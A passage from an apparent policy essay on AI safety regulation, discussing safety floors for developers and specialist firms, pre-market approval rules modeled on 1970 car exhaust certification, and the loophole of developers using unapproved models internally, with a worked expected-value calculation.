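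The floor also has to apply to the right companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety floor for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no floor would, because the developer cuts its own safety work and leaves the specialist to make up the difference. Suitable floors for both can improve safety and leave both companies better off, since each can rely on the other to do its share. The analysis assumes strict penalties, so it doesn't show how to make a floor credible.

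**A rule can bar release until the developer meets the standard.** Most laws take effect against a firm that breaks them only if officials act. Under this rule, an AI model stays off the market unless officials approve it, even if they delay or fail to decide. The 1970 exhaust law worked this way, requiring a certificate for each new car model.

If every developer fails at once, though, the government has to either relax the standard or block the industry's new products. Kleit's game suggests that developers may fail badly on purpose to force that choice. The government's threat to block new products is more believable for AI than it was for cars, because a developer can keep selling its older models, but those sales also make the penalty smaller.

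Internal use is a bigger weakness. *AI Behind Closed Doors* expects developers that automate their research to replace the AI system that does it whenever they have a better one, which may leave too little time to test each new system. A ban on release would not affect this. If using a blocked model internally cut the developer's loss from $1 billion to $500 million, the research would be worth:

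0.5 × $500 million × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25) = $137.5 million

The developer would not invest, even with the higher chance of enforcement. The rule would also have to cover internal use, and officials would then need to know about a model before the public had seen it.
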